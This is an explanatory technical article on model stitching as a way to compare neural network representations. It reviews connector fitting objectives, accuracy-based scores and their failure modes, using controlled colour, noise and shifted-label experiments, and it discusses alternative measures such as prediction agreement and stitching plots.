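# Judging Model Stitching by More Than Task Accuracy

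## Stitched networks and the usual test of accuracy

Model stitching is a method for comparing two trained neural networks. A researcher joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another with a small trainable map, then checks whether the combined network still performs the task. If it does, researchers usually conclude that the two networks process their inputs in similar ways. The method comes from computer vision, and most evidence about it still concerns image classifiers, although researchers now apply it to language models too.

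"Still performs the task" nearly always means accuracy, the share of test inputs that the combined network classifies correctly.

### Layers, activations and representations

A neural network is a chain of functions, its layers. An image enters as a list of numbers, each layer turns one list into another, and the last list is the output. In a classifier with ten classes the output is ten probabilities, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. A network $f$ with $m$ layers is written

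$$f = f_m \circ \cdots \circ f_1,$$

where $\circ$ means that the function on the right acts first.

An intermediate layer's activations are the numbers it produces for an input. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define the representation at a layer as the table of its activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Two such tables are hard to compare directly because training starts from random weights, so neuron 5 in one network need not correspond to neuron 5 in another, even if both networks learned from the same data. Some methods compare the geometry of the two tables (representational similarity) and others compare only the final outputs (functional similarity). Stitching is usually counted as functional because it is judged by the final output, even though it connects the networks at intermediate layers.

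### Building the stitched network

Cut a trained network $f$ after layer $i$ and keep the first part, $f_{\leq i} = f_i \circ \cdots \circ f_1$. Cut a second trained network $g$ after layer $j$ and keep the last part, $g_{>j}$, which is everything from layer $j+1$ to the output. Then put a map $T$ between them. In the notation of Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, the result is

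$$h = g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\leq i}.$$

An input passes through the early layers of $f$, $T$ converts the activations into something of the right size for $g$, and the late layers of $g$ turn that into a prediction. Both $f$ and $g$ stay frozen, so training changes only $T$. Here $f$ is the sender, $g$ the receiver, $T$ the connector and $h$ the stitched network. (Papers also call the sender the source, front or bottom model, the receiver the target, end or top model, and the connector the stitch or stitching layer.)

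Model stitching goes back to Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. The method needs some connector between the two networks. When Lenc and Vedaldi plugged one ImageNet classifier's early layers into another's late layers without one, the hybrid got more than 99% of images wrong.

A powerful connector would be no better, because with enough capacity $T$ could learn the task by itself, and success would then provide no information about the sender. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) showed in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that retraining all of the late layers, instead of a small connector, could fail to distinguish a trained sender from a randomly initialised one.

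The common compromise is an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant offset. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid of positions, each with a list of channel values. A 1×1 convolution applies the same affine map at every position, so it can mix channels but cannot move information between positions. Between two layers of 64 channels, this connector has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 adjustable numbers, compared with about 11 million in ResNet-18, a standard small image classifier. In transformers, which split their input into tokens (patches of an image or pieces of words), the connector applies the same affine map to every token.

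Because the 1×1 convolution is linear, it can also merge with a neighbouring convolutional layer, so a network stitched from two networks of the same design can keep that design. Bansal and colleagues tried larger convolutions, up to 9×9, and found hardly any effect on test error.

### Three ways to fit the connector

Hard-label fitting trains $T$ on the true labels $y$ of the task:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log h(x)_y\right].$$

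Here $h(x)_y$ is the probability the stitched network assigns to the correct class, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The receiver's own predictions do not appear in the formula.

Soft-label fitting trains $T$ to reproduce the probabilities that the whole, unstitched receiver gives for the same input:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\sum_c g(x)_c \log h(x)_c\right],$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. Suppose the receiver looks at a picture of a cat and outputs 60% dog, 40% cat. Hard-label fitting pushes the stitched network towards "cat". Soft-label fitting pushes it towards 60% dog, the receiver's mistake included.

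Direct matching ignores the output altogether and fits $T$ to the receiver's own activations at the joining layer:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\lVert T(f_{\leq i}(x)) - g_{\leq j}(x)\big\rVert.$$

With an affine $T$, this becomes a least-squares problem that can be solved in closed form, without gradient training. Balogh and Jelasity solved it with 100 training images. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes a similar method for language models from the same family, which fits affine maps between their residual streams by minimizing mean squared error. A residual stream is the running vector to which each transformer layer adds its result. The stitched model's next-token prediction came close to the reference.

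The distinction between direct matching and fitting through the output comes from Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. They group hard and soft labels together as "task loss matching" because the two gave highly correlated results in their experiments. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, keep them separate because they found cases where the two behave differently, so the choice of objective can change the conclusion about a pair of networks.

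### Relative accuracy and the stitching penalty

Whichever way the researcher fits $T$, the usual score compares the stitched network with the unstitched receiver on test data. Csiszárik and colleagues report relative accuracy:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy of } h}{\text{accuracy of } g}.$$

Bansal and colleagues subtract instead of dividing. Their stitching penalty is the error of the best stitched network that the permitted family of connectors allows, minus the error of the receiver:

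$$\text{penalty} = \inf_{T}\,\mathcal{L}(g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\leq i}) - \mathcal{L}(g),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, usually the test error. In practice they train $T$ by gradient descent and take the result as an approximation of the best one. If the receiver is 95% accurate and the stitched network 92%, the relative accuracy is about 0.97 and the penalty is 3 percentage points. A negative penalty is possible, and means that the sender's layers did better than the ones they replaced.

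Both scores depend on the direction of stitching, since layers from $f$ may work well in $g$ even when layers from $g$ fail in $f$. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) therefore computes relative accuracy in both directions and keeps the lower value.

In Lenc and Vedaldi's first results, error tended to rise with the depth of the cut, a pattern that later work repeated. Their receiver was AlexNet, an early deep image classifier with a top-1 error of 43% on ImageNet. The error was still 43% when the first convolutional layer came from another ImageNet classifier and the connector was fitted on hard labels. It rose to 46% when the cut came after the second, third or fourth convolutional layer, and to 50% after the fifth. A sender trained on photographs of places did as well at the first layer, but the error rose to 65% at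 the fifth. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic and interchangeable, while deep ones are more specific to their task.

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues turned this into a broader claim. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The networks in each pair differed only in their random initialisation. The designs ranged from a five-layer convolutional network to a 164-layer ResNet and a vision transformer. They stitched each pair at layer after layer, and the added error was at most about 3%. They also stitched networks that had learned their features without labels into supervised ones, with at most about 5% added error. Putting layers from a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000 improved the second network.

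Bansal and colleagues compared these results with two extreme pictures of training. In the "snowflakes" picture, every successful network has its own incompatible internals. In the "Anna Karenina" picture, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, successful networks end up with roughly the same representations. The researchers took the low penalties as evidence for the Anna Karenina picture, and conjectured that for natural designs and data, nearly any two networks trained by the same procedure can be stitched at every layer.

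To test whether the connector was doing the learning, they used an untrained, randomly initialised sender. The penalty was high, especially at late layers. This is good evidence that an affine connector cannot build a classifier out of unstructured features. It is weaker evidence about the trained senders people want to compare, because their late layers have already sorted the inputs by class.

Accuracy remains the standard test. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call two large vision models stitchable if the stitched model loses little accuracy compared with the receiver. The acceptable loss is a judgment call. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) require the stitched network to equal or beat the receiver, while the 2021 work allowed a few points of added error.

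### Equal accuracy with different behaviour

Suppose a receiver and a stitched network each classify 90 of the same 100 test images correctly. The relative accuracy is 1 and the penalty is 0, regardless of which images each network gets wrong. If both networks get the same ten images wrong, their predictions differ on at most ten images, and on none if they also pick the same wrong classes. If the stitched network gets ten other images wrong, their predictions differ on 20.

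This happens with real networks. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained medical image classifiers in batches of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Of 1,000 networks, all but two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their batch. Yet the share of test samples on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cell images to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. One differing prediction among the 50 is enough to count a sample, so two networks picked at random would disagree on a smaller share. Measured accuracies also varied most on breast ultrasound, so some of those networks may really have been better than others. Still, the networks in each batch shared a design, a training set and nearly all of their starting weights, and a stitched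 network and its receiver usually have less in common.

The problem is worst when accuracy is close to perfect. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argue in *Beyond accuracy* that when image classifiers and people both perform almost perfectly, their similar accuracy is very weak evidence that they use similar strategies.

### Compatibility or compensation

A stitched network's high score has two possible explanations. The first is representational compatibility, meaning that the sender's representation contains what the receiver uses, in a form that a simple map can translate. The second is connector compensation, meaning that the connector has learned a new way to produce the right answers instead of translating one representation into the other.

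In the original stitching work, Lenc and Vedaldi defined two representations as equivalent if some map takes the activations of one approximately to those of the other for every input. However, they fitted the connectors in their stitching experiments to the labels and scored them on classification error, so a connector can pass that test without meeting the definition.

An affine map might manage this if, for example, the sender has already gathered its inputs into ten tight clusters, one per class. An affine map can send ten points in general position to any ten targets, so the connector only has to find, for each class, some pattern of activations that makes the receiver's late layers output the right label. The pattern need not resemble anything the receiver produces on real images. Almudévar and Ortega point out that a deterministic connector cannot create information about the labels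 that the sender's representation lacks. Compensation is consistent with that limit, because the class information comes from the sender and only the route through the receiver is new. Smith and colleagues got full marks on the accuracy test this way even with a sender trained only on colour and a receiver trained only on shape.

The two explanations imply different results on measures other than accuracy. The stitched network and the receiver share every layer after $j$, so any difference in their outputs must come from the input to those layers. If $T(f_{\leq i}(x))$ is close to $g_{\leq j}(x)$ in the respects that matter to the later layers, then $h(x)$ is close to $g(x)$ on each input. The stitched network should then give similar probabilities to the receiver and make many of the same mistakes. If an altered image misleads both original networks in the same way, it should mislead the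 stitched network too. The connector's output should also resemble the receiver's ordinary activations, at least in the respects that matter to the later layers. It need not match them exactly, since those layers may ignore some directions.

If the connector is compensating, the stitched network is expected to give correct answers only on inputs like those used to fit the connector. Its mistakes and probabilities can differ from the receiver's, and its activations can lie far outside the receiver's normal range. Soft-label fitting complicates the comparison because it trains the connector to imitate the receiver's outputs, so even a compensating connector can reproduce some of the receiver's mistakes.

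High accuracy also makes the explanations much harder to tell apart. If the receiver and the stitched network are both 99% accurate, they must agree on at least 98% of inputs, whichever explanation is true. Most of the useful evidence must come from inputs that the receiver gets wrong or is unsure about, and from inputs unlike those used for fitting.

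## Cases in which accuracy gives the wrong verdict

Nobody knows beforehand whether the representations of two ordinary trained networks are compatible, so there is no known answer to check a measure against. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling what the training images contained. If only colour predicts the label in a network's training images, the network must be classifying by colour, regardless of its stitching score.

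They challenged the inference that networks use similar information if they can be stitched together. Bansal and colleagues had argued that two networks of the same design with very different internal representations would not stitch together at every layer without losing accuracy. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, held that if two representations can serve similar purposes, "in some sense they encode similar information".

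Most experiments use ResNet-18 for both sender and receiver. The researchers cut both networks at the same point, either before one of the four residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) or before the final linear classifier. The connector is a 1×1 convolution with a step before and after it that rescales each channel. They fitted it on hard labels and counted a stitch as successful if its accuracy was at least as high as the receiver's.

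### Case (a): colour senders and a digit receiver

MNIST is a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Smith and colleagues made four coloured versions of it and named each network after the version it was trained on.

| Image set | Background colour | Digit in the image | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | fixed by the digit (red for 0, green for 1, and so on) | yes | the digit, and so equally the colour |
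| Digit | random | yes | the digit |
| Colour | random | yes | the colour |
| Colour-Only | one of the same ten colours | none | the colour |

Each background colour also varies slightly from image to image, so a network cannot memorise exact colour values. A Digit network has to classify by shape because colour is unrelated to its labels. A Colour network has to classify by colour because shape is unrelated to its labels, and a Colour-Only network was trained on images without digits.

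The receiver in case (a) is a Digit network, and the researchers fitted and tested the connector on Correlated images. On those images the unstitched receiver is 97.8% accurate, averaged over five initialisations. A Colour sender and a Colour-Only sender each raised this to 99.9% when the cut was before the first block. The Colour sender also gave higher accuracy than the unstitched receiver at the four later cuts. By the usual standard, a network that classifies by colour is therefore fully compatible with one that classifies by shape.

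Accuracy cannot reveal the difference because colour and digit always point to the same label in the Correlated images. Images in which they conflict would separate the two rules, but the standard test contains none. Almudévar and Ortega give a formal version of the problem. Write $Z_f$ for the sender's representation, $Z_g$ for the receiver's and $Y$ for the label. If the receiver's late layers make the best possible use of $Z_g$, and the connector can be any function, then perfect stitching is equivalent to

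$$I(Z_g; Y \mid Z_f) = 0.$$

The condition means that once $Z_f$ is known, $Z_g$ adds no information about the label. In the Correlated images, the background colour completely determines $Y$, so the condition holds for any sender that preserves colour, regardless of what $Z_g$ contains about shape. Real connectors are much weaker than "any function", but hard-label fitting still trains them only to predict the label.

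Case (a) shows that the two networks *use* different information, but not that the sender's representation lacks what the receiver needs. A network that ignores shape in its final decision may still pass shape along in its early layers. This is especially likely at the first cut, where the sender contributes a single convolutional layer. Some of the high accuracy could then come from real information about the digits that the connector found in the sender's representation.

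### Case (b): colour patches with no digits

In case (b), Smith and colleagues prevented shape information from leaking through by fitting and testing the connector on plain colour patches, which contain no digits or other shapes. The sender is a Colour-Only network, and the receivers are networks trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST, with an accuracy of 99.0% on digits.

The stitched network was 100% accurate at every cut. Late layers trained to distinguish handwritten digits now output one digit class for red patches and another for green ones. The sender's activations contain no information about digits, so despite the perfect accuracy, the connector cannot be translating the sender's representation of a digit into the receiver's.

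One could object that the 100% and the 99.0% come from different tasks, since the receiver's baseline was measured on digits while the stitched network only had to sort ten colours. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the original stitching procedure, in which both networks and the connector share one task. They used different tasks deliberately, because sharing a task makes leaks possible. The two cases are best considered together, because (a) follows the normal procedure and (b) rules out the leak.

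An untrained sender also scored 100% at every cut in this setting, unlike the untrained senders that Bansal and colleagues had tried on CIFAR-10. To find out why, Smith and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the activations of untrained ResNet-18 networks. The classifier was 100% accurate on colour patches at every depth, while its accuracy on greyscale digits fell from about 98% in the early layers to 83% at the end. Random convolutions evidently leave plain colours easy to tell apart, so the connector could use those differences even though the sender had learned nothing. A connector that passes the untrained-sender check on one dataset may therefore still fail it on another.

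### Case (c): random noise instead of a sender

Case (c) has no sender network. For each class, Smith and colleagues drew one random point in the space of activations at the joining layer, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. They added small random offsets to that point to produce 6,000 samples for fitting the connector and 1,000 for testing. At the second block of ResNet-18, each sample is 3,136 numbers, arranged as 64 maps of 7×7. The samples don't come from images, and the class labels are arbitrary names for the clusters.

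The noise stitched successfully into the Digit receiver. A ten-class toy network may be easy to fool, so the researchers also tried a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 clusters to match its 1,000 classes. This receiver is 76.13% accurate on photographs. Its accuracy on the noise was 4.77% with the connector before the first block, 4.11% before the second, 96.59% before the third, and 100% from the fourth onwards. A second set of ImageNet weights, with a baseline of 80.86%, gave 99.8% before the third block and 100% at the later cuts the researchers tried.

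The low scores at the first two blocks are hard to interpret because Smith and colleagues fitted each connector for 20 passes through the data without tuning, and they suspect that longer fitting might have worked there too. From the third block on, the accuracy test ranks pure noise above the receiver's own early layers, which is absurd as a judgment about representations. This happens because accuracy measures only whether the labels are correct, and a sample from cluster 412 does come out as class 412.

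This case also limits which other measures a researcher can use. A noise sample doesn't come from an image, so there is no original receiver output to compare with the stitched output.

### Case (d): one network with shifted labels

In case (d) the sender and the receiver are the same network. Smith and colleagues trained a network on greyscale MNIST, cut it in two, and rejoined the halves through a connector. They then fitted the connector on MNIST images with every label moved up by one, so that a picture of a 7 had the label 8 and a picture of a 9 had the label 0. They did the same with networks trained on the Correlated and Colour-Only images.

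The stitched networks matched the original accuracy (99% for greyscale MNIST and 100% for the other two), especially at the later cuts. The greyscale network always lost some accuracy at early cuts, while the Colour-Only network sometimes reached 100% even before the first block. The researchers tried every possible shift for one MNIST network, and the curves looked alike for all shifts except zero.

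Here the two representations are perfectly compatible because they are identical, and a connector that changed nothing would reproduce the receiver exactly. But that connector would get nearly every shifted label wrong. A connector that scores close to 100% must turn the activations for a 7 into activations that the later layers classify as an 8. So compensation can occur even between compatible networks. The verdict in case (d) is about the fitted connector, and a measure computed only from the two networks would miss the compensation.

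Accuracy also doesn't reveal the problem, because the researchers scored the stitched network against the same shifted labels they had used for fitting. The network would disagree with the receiver's own predictions on almost every image.

### Why separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues attribute all of these results largely to well-separated clusters of activations, one per class. It doesn't matter whether colour, shape or a random number generator produced the clusters, as long as the connector can send each one to the right class.

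Hernandez and colleagues had arrived at a similar idea from a different experiment. They trained small ResNets of 16 designs on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of each network into every block of the others. They expected a layer to work only in place of layers at a similar depth. Instead, late sender layers worked well in front of much earlier receiver layers, which normally take input that has been processed far less. They considered that networks might keep most of an image's detail throughout, so that late layers could still pass it on. If networks instead gradually discard everything except the class, the connector "need only make sure that it transfers the class information". They also suspected that the connector might produce unrealistic activations that happen to trigger the right answer. A connector could both pass on only the class and produce unrealistic activations, and cases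 (b) and (c) look like examples of this.

To test the clustering account, Smith and colleagues widened the clusters in the noise. They kept the cluster centres fixed and raised the size of the offsets in steps from the original 0.1. They stitched this noise before the third block of one MNIST network and one Colour-Only network.

| Receiver | Accuracy with offsets of size 0.5 | Size 0.9 | Size 0.99 | Size 1.0 |
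|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Colour-Only | 99.8% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 96.6% |

The unstitched MNIST network was 98% accurate, so the same kind of noise passes the accuracy test with a cluster width of 0.5 and fails it with a width of 0.9. A researcher can therefore make noise look compatible or incompatible by choosing the width.

The trend fits the account, but the test was small, with one network of each kind, and Smith and colleagues did not measure how separable the clusters were. A rough calculation suggests that the clusters barely overlapped even at the widest setting. For 28×28 images, the activations before the third block of ResNet-18 have 2,048 coordinates. Two random centres between 0 and 1 differ by an average of 1/6 per coordinate in squared distance, so they lie about $\sqrt{2048/6} \approx 18$ apart. Offsets of size 1 spread the samples by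 only about 1 along the line between the centres. The researchers also clipped all values to between 0 and 1, but this has little effect on the estimate. An ideal classifier would therefore still make almost no mistakes. Accuracy probably fell because the connector must apply the same mixing rule at every position, so it and the frozen layers could no longer use the separation. "Well separated" should therefore mean separated in a way that this connector and receiver can use.

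Another result supports the same conclusion. Stitching into the large ImageNet receivers became easier when the researchers used fewer noise clusters. With two clusters, the connector reached 100% accuracy after one pass through the data.

### Gains in both directions

Case (a) raises a second problem, because the stitched network did better than the receiver. Bansal and colleagues took such gains as evidence that the sender has the better representation, and they considered being able to show this an advantage of stitching over measures that give only a distance.

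Smith and colleagues swapped the sender and receiver to test whether a gain in accuracy means that the sender has the better representation. Putting the Colour-Only network's early layers into the Digit network raised accuracy on Correlated images from 97.8% to 99.9%. Putting the Digit network's early layers into the Colour-Only network raised it from 68.6% to 98.5%. Under that interpretation, each network would have a better representation than the other, which is a contradiction.

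Much of the gain seems to come from the connector. Stitching the Digit network to itself with the ordinary labels raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%. The sender in that case supplies the network's own representation, so 1.7 of the 2.1 points gained with the Colour-Only sender are available without a new sender. The Digit network was trained on random backgrounds, and fitting a connector on Correlated images lets it adapt for the first time to data in which colour predicts the label. The Colour-Only network had even more room to improve, since its training images contained no digits.

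This problem does not invalidate every gain reported in the literature. In the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, early layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but early layers from the narrower network did not improve the wider one, so no contradiction arose. Mai and colleagues address the adaptation problem directly by comparing each stitched network with both of its parents stitched to themselves. They joined DINOv2, a large vision model trained only on images, to SigLIP2, which was trained on images paired with text. When stitched near the end of the networks, the two combined versions scored 71.8% and 72.2% on a satellite image task, compared with 69.9% and 68.9% for the self-stitched parents. They conclude that the two models contribute complementary knowledge.

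That is a reasonable reading of their gain, and it is better supported than it would be by a comparison with the plain receiver. But it still concerns how much information about the labels the combined network can extract. The Colour-Only sender also beat the self-stitched Digit receiver, by 99.9% to 99.5%, and that extra accuracy does not show whether the two networks recognise digits in the same way.

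### Where the evidence is thinner

The cases with a clear answer are toy tasks, apart from case (c), where the sender is obviously just noise. Results with natural data are more mixed. Smith and colleagues also stitched trained ResNet-50 networks, including one trained on Stylized ImageNet. That dataset alters textures so that they no longer predict the class, which pushes a network to rely on shape, whereas ordinary ImageNet networks tend to rely on texture. They also stitched an ImageNet network into one that recognises ten bird species from spectrograms of their songs.

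| Sender → receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Accuracy to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.39% | 58.61% | 61.53% | 65.31% | 70.43% | 74.34% | 60.18% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.61% | 11.23% | 17.60% | 30.26% | 45.45% | 49.17% | 76.13% |
| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15.40% | 19.00% | 25.00% | 46.20% | 75.60% | 88.40% | 77.98% |

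The columns show which part of the receiver follows the connector. ImageNet layers pass the test in the Stylized network from the third block on, but in the birdsong network they pass only immediately before the classifier. Stylized layers fail at every position in the ImageNet network.

That failure is weak evidence that the accuracy test can distinguish a shape-based network from a texture-based one, because stitching the same two kinds of network in the opposite direction succeeds. The clustering account explains the failure more simply. The Stylized network classifies only 56% of its own test images correctly, so its classes are already poorly separated, and the best stitched version gets fairly close to that figure. The verdict also depends on the baseline. Smith and colleagues required the stitched network to match the ImageNet receiver's accuracy on ordinary photographs. The same receiver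 is only 7.15% accurate on Stylized images, and the stitch succeeds at every cut against that baseline.

The right answer for these pairs is also unknown. An ImageNet network and a Stylized one may well share much of their information. Smith and colleagues therefore treat the natural-image results as supporting evidence and base their claims on the controlled experiments. Each natural-image result also comes from a single run.

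The toy results also vary with the design of the network. In a small, older type of convolutional network, colour layers scored about 77% at the first two cuts, well below the digit receiver's 88%, and about 97% to 98% at the next two. Restricting the connector did not help to tell good stitches from bad. With a light penalty on large connector weights, a colour sender still reached at least 99.9% in a digit receiver. Heavier penalties broke some of those stitches but also damaged stitches between a network and itself.

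Athanasiadis and colleagues provide some independent confirmation on CIFAR-10. They trained a sender on images with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class, and it did barely better than chance on ordinary images. It still stitched well into an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the deep layers, whichever objective they used to fit the connector. They fitted and tested the connector on images that contained both the pixel and the normal picture, so the result resembles case (a), and ordinary image information may likewise have passed through the sender.

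## Fitting the connector and choosing what to compare it with

Before computing a better measure than accuracy, a researcher has to decide how to fit the connector and which reference scores to compare the result with. Depending on those choices, 95% agreement with the receiver can be good evidence of compatibility or almost none.

### When the score is also the training loss

For any input, the soft-label loss is lowest when $h(x) = g(x)$, which also gives perfect agreement. So 95% agreement from a connector fitted on soft labels mostly shows how closely training can make the connector reproduce the receiver's outputs. The same 95% would mean more if the fitting had not used those outputs.

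Testing on held-out data solves only part of this problem. It shows that the connector has not simply memorised its training inputs, but a compensating connector that imitates the receiver on training images will probably do so on test images from the same source.

The other objectives have similar problems. Csiszárik and colleagues started a connector from the least-squares solution of direct matching, then trained it further on the output loss. The output loss improved, but the fit to the receiver's activations got worse. That fit could not have improved, because the least-squares solution already had the smallest distance to those activations. A researcher would therefore prefer the initial connector if judging by activation distance, but the trained one if judging by output.

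Training the connector on hard labels encourages agreement with the receiver less directly, because the receiver's own outputs don't enter the loss. But wherever the receiver is right, its prediction matches the true label, so training for accuracy also trains for agreement. If the receiver is 95% accurate, its predictions differ from the labels on only 5% of inputs.

It's unclear how much the choice between hard and soft labels matters. Csiszárik and colleagues found highly correlated results with the two, but in networks that shared a design and differed in initialisation. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly also gives soft labels close to the true labels on those images, which may be why the two losses led to similar connectors. Athanasiadis and colleagues saw the clearest difference when they fitted connectors on artificial inputs that the sender represents almost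 exactly like real ones. For a sender that relied on a coloured pixel, agreement with the receiver fell to chance under soft labels but stayed high under hard labels. The earlier correlation came from similar networks on ordinary data, so it doesn't show that the two objectives are interchangeable.

### Matching the receiver's later layers

Athanasiadis and colleagues argue that fitting through the output can be too forgiving, because the connector may exploit irregularities in how the receiver decides. They consider direct matching too strict, because it penalises errors in every direction of the activation space, including directions that the later layers ignore. Their compromise, functional latent alignment, compares activations at the joining layer and at the layers after it:

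$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{l=j}^{k-1} C_l\, \frac{\big\lVert g_{[j+1:l]}\big(T(f_{\leq i}(x))\big) - g_{\leq l}(x)\big\rVert}{\lVert g_{\leq l}(x)\rVert}\right].$$

$k$ is the number of layers in the receiver, and $g_{[j+1:l]}$ is its layers from $j+1$ to $l$. When $l=j$ there are no such layers, so that term is ordinary direct matching. Dividing by the size of the receiver's activations stops layers with large values from dominating. The weights $C_l$ add up to 1 and are equal by default. The sum ends just before the classifier, so the loss does not include the output.

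Mai and colleagues keep only the last term of such a sum. Their final feature matching minimises

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\lVert g_{[j+1:N]}\big(T(f_{\leq i}(x))\big) - g_{\leq N}(x)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the last layer before the classifier. They adopted it after direct matching gave a misleading picture of large vision models. When they stitched SigLIP2 into DINOv2, the error at the joining layer was tiny, on the order of $10^{-3}$, but the error in the final features was much larger, especially for early cuts. The frozen layers in between had apparently amplified small mismatches. Final feature matching greatly reduced the final error at early cuts and kept the error at the joining layer about as low as before.

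Final feature matching also improved accuracy. The test used fMoW, a dataset of satellite images in 62 land-use categories, with DINOv2 as the sender, SigLIP2 as the receiver and a cut after layer 18 of 24. A linear classifier on the final features scored 45.3% after direct matching and 55.7% after final feature matching. SigLIP2 alone scored 53.5%, and a perfect imitation of it would have scored the same. The extra 2.2 points, if they are more than noise, therefore come from differences between the stitched model's final features and SigLIP2's.

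Prediction agreement is not an independent test under either objective. Both objectives are computed on the final features, which feed into a linear classifier, so if those features match, the predictions match too.

A low score can also result from poor connector training. Mai and colleagues trained the DINOv2-to-SigLIP2 connector with a cut after layer 2. They got 25.1% accuracy when they trained it on labels from a random start, and 51.7% when they used final feature matching before training on labels. Csiszárik and colleagues compared 50 random starts with 50 least-squares starts for a pair of networks. The least-squares starts did consistently well, but some of the random starts got stuck at poor solutions. A stitched network's score is therefore only a lower bound on what its family of connectors can achieve. Klabunde and colleagues also list connector training among the sources of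 unstable results.

### Fitting by one objective and judging by another

The practical remedy is to fit the connector with one objective and judge it on held-out data, using a score it was not trained to optimize.

| Fitting objective | What training brings close | Scores that become weak evidence | Scores that remain more informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | predictions and true labels | accuracy, and agreement where the receiver is right | agreement where the receiver is wrong, activation distance |
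| Soft labels | output probabilities | agreement, divergence of probabilities, shared errors | activation distance |
| Final feature matching | last features before the classifier | agreement and shared errors, for the most part | distance at the joining layer |
| Functional latent alignment | features from the joining layer onwards | activation distance, and most of agreement | behaviour on unfamiliar inputs |
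| Direct matching | activations at the joining layer | distance at the joining layer | accuracy, agreement, shared errors |

Direct matching followed by a test of agreement is the cleanest combination in the table. Direct matching uses no labels or receiver outputs, so high agreement on new inputs can't be a by-product of training on either. Fitting on hard labels and checking agreement on inputs the receiver gets wrong is a useful second check, because training on those labels pushes towards the correct class and away from the receiver's answer.

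One drawback of this approach is that direct matching may reject networks that are compatible in every respect the receiver uses. In experiments by Csiszárik and colleagues, accuracy collapsed after direct matching at several layers of ResNet-20, although fitting through the output gave nearly perfect relative accuracy at those layers. A high score after direct matching is therefore more informative than a low one. Restricting the test to the receiver's mistakes leaves much less data. A 95% accurate receiver makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 test images, and an agreement rate near 50% on those 500 has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Using several objectives also means fitting several connectors, although direct matching with an affine map adds little work.

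### Reference scores and the stitching plot

An agreement of 90% is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. The most basic reference is the identity stitch, in which the sender and receiver are the same network, cut at the same layer. The connector only has to leave the activations unchanged, which an affine map can do, so the expected agreement is 100% and any shortfall comes from the fitting.

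Soft-label fitting can fail to recover even this trivial connector. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that it did so for ViT-Base, a medium-sized vision transformer, on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The effect was much milder for ResNet-18. When the identity stitch fails, low agreement between two different networks under the same procedure is weak evidence that they are incompatible.

Balogh and Jelasity built a harder test from self-stitching. They stitched each residual or transformer block of a network to every block of the same network, including itself, and checked whether the block came out as most similar to itself. With connectors trained on labels and scored by relative accuracy, it did in 63.75% of cases for ResNet-18 and only 24.17% for a small vision transformer. Guessing would give 12.5% and 8.3%, since the networks have eight and twelve blocks. Direct matching was right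 every time. The label-trained connectors had started from the direct-matching solution, so the further training must have caused the errors. Some errors may be near-ties, because many pairs of blocks reach almost the same relative accuracy, but a score that produces so many near-ties is not much use for ranking layers.

A self-stitch can have full accuracy even when its connector is far from the identity. Csiszárik and colleagues started a connector at the identity and trained it to keep its accuracy while lowering CKA, a common measure of the geometric similarity between two sets of activations. CKA fell from 1 to below 0.7, while accuracy hardly changed.

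The next reference is the agreement between the whole sender and the whole receiver, which needs no connector. Athanasiadis and colleagues call it $Q$ and use it as the end point of a stitching plot, a format they took from Balogh and Jelasity's work on robust networks. The horizontal axis shows the cut number, and the vertical axis shows agreement probability, a score for how much two sets of output probabilities overlap. With $M$ possible cuts, the plot starts at $(0, 100\%)$, where the receiver is compared with itself, and ends at $(M+1, Q)$, where no receiver layers are left. Their ResNet-18 has nine cuts, so the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 10.

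For similar networks, Athanasiadis and colleagues expect a smooth passage from 100% to $Q$. Suppose $Q$ is 90%. There are a few patterns to look for:

- **A gradual slide from 100% to 90%.** Replacing more of the receiver makes the network more like the sender, as one would expect if the layers were interchangeable.
- **A fall to 60% at cut 4, then a recovery to 90%.** At cut 4 the stitched network resembles the receiver less than the sender does on its own. Either the two halves don't fit together there or the fitting failed. An identity stitch at the same cut helps to tell these apart.
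- **Nearly 100% up to cut 9, then a drop to 90%.** The stitched network agrees with the receiver more than the complete sender does. After soft-label fitting this may be nothing more than successful imitation.

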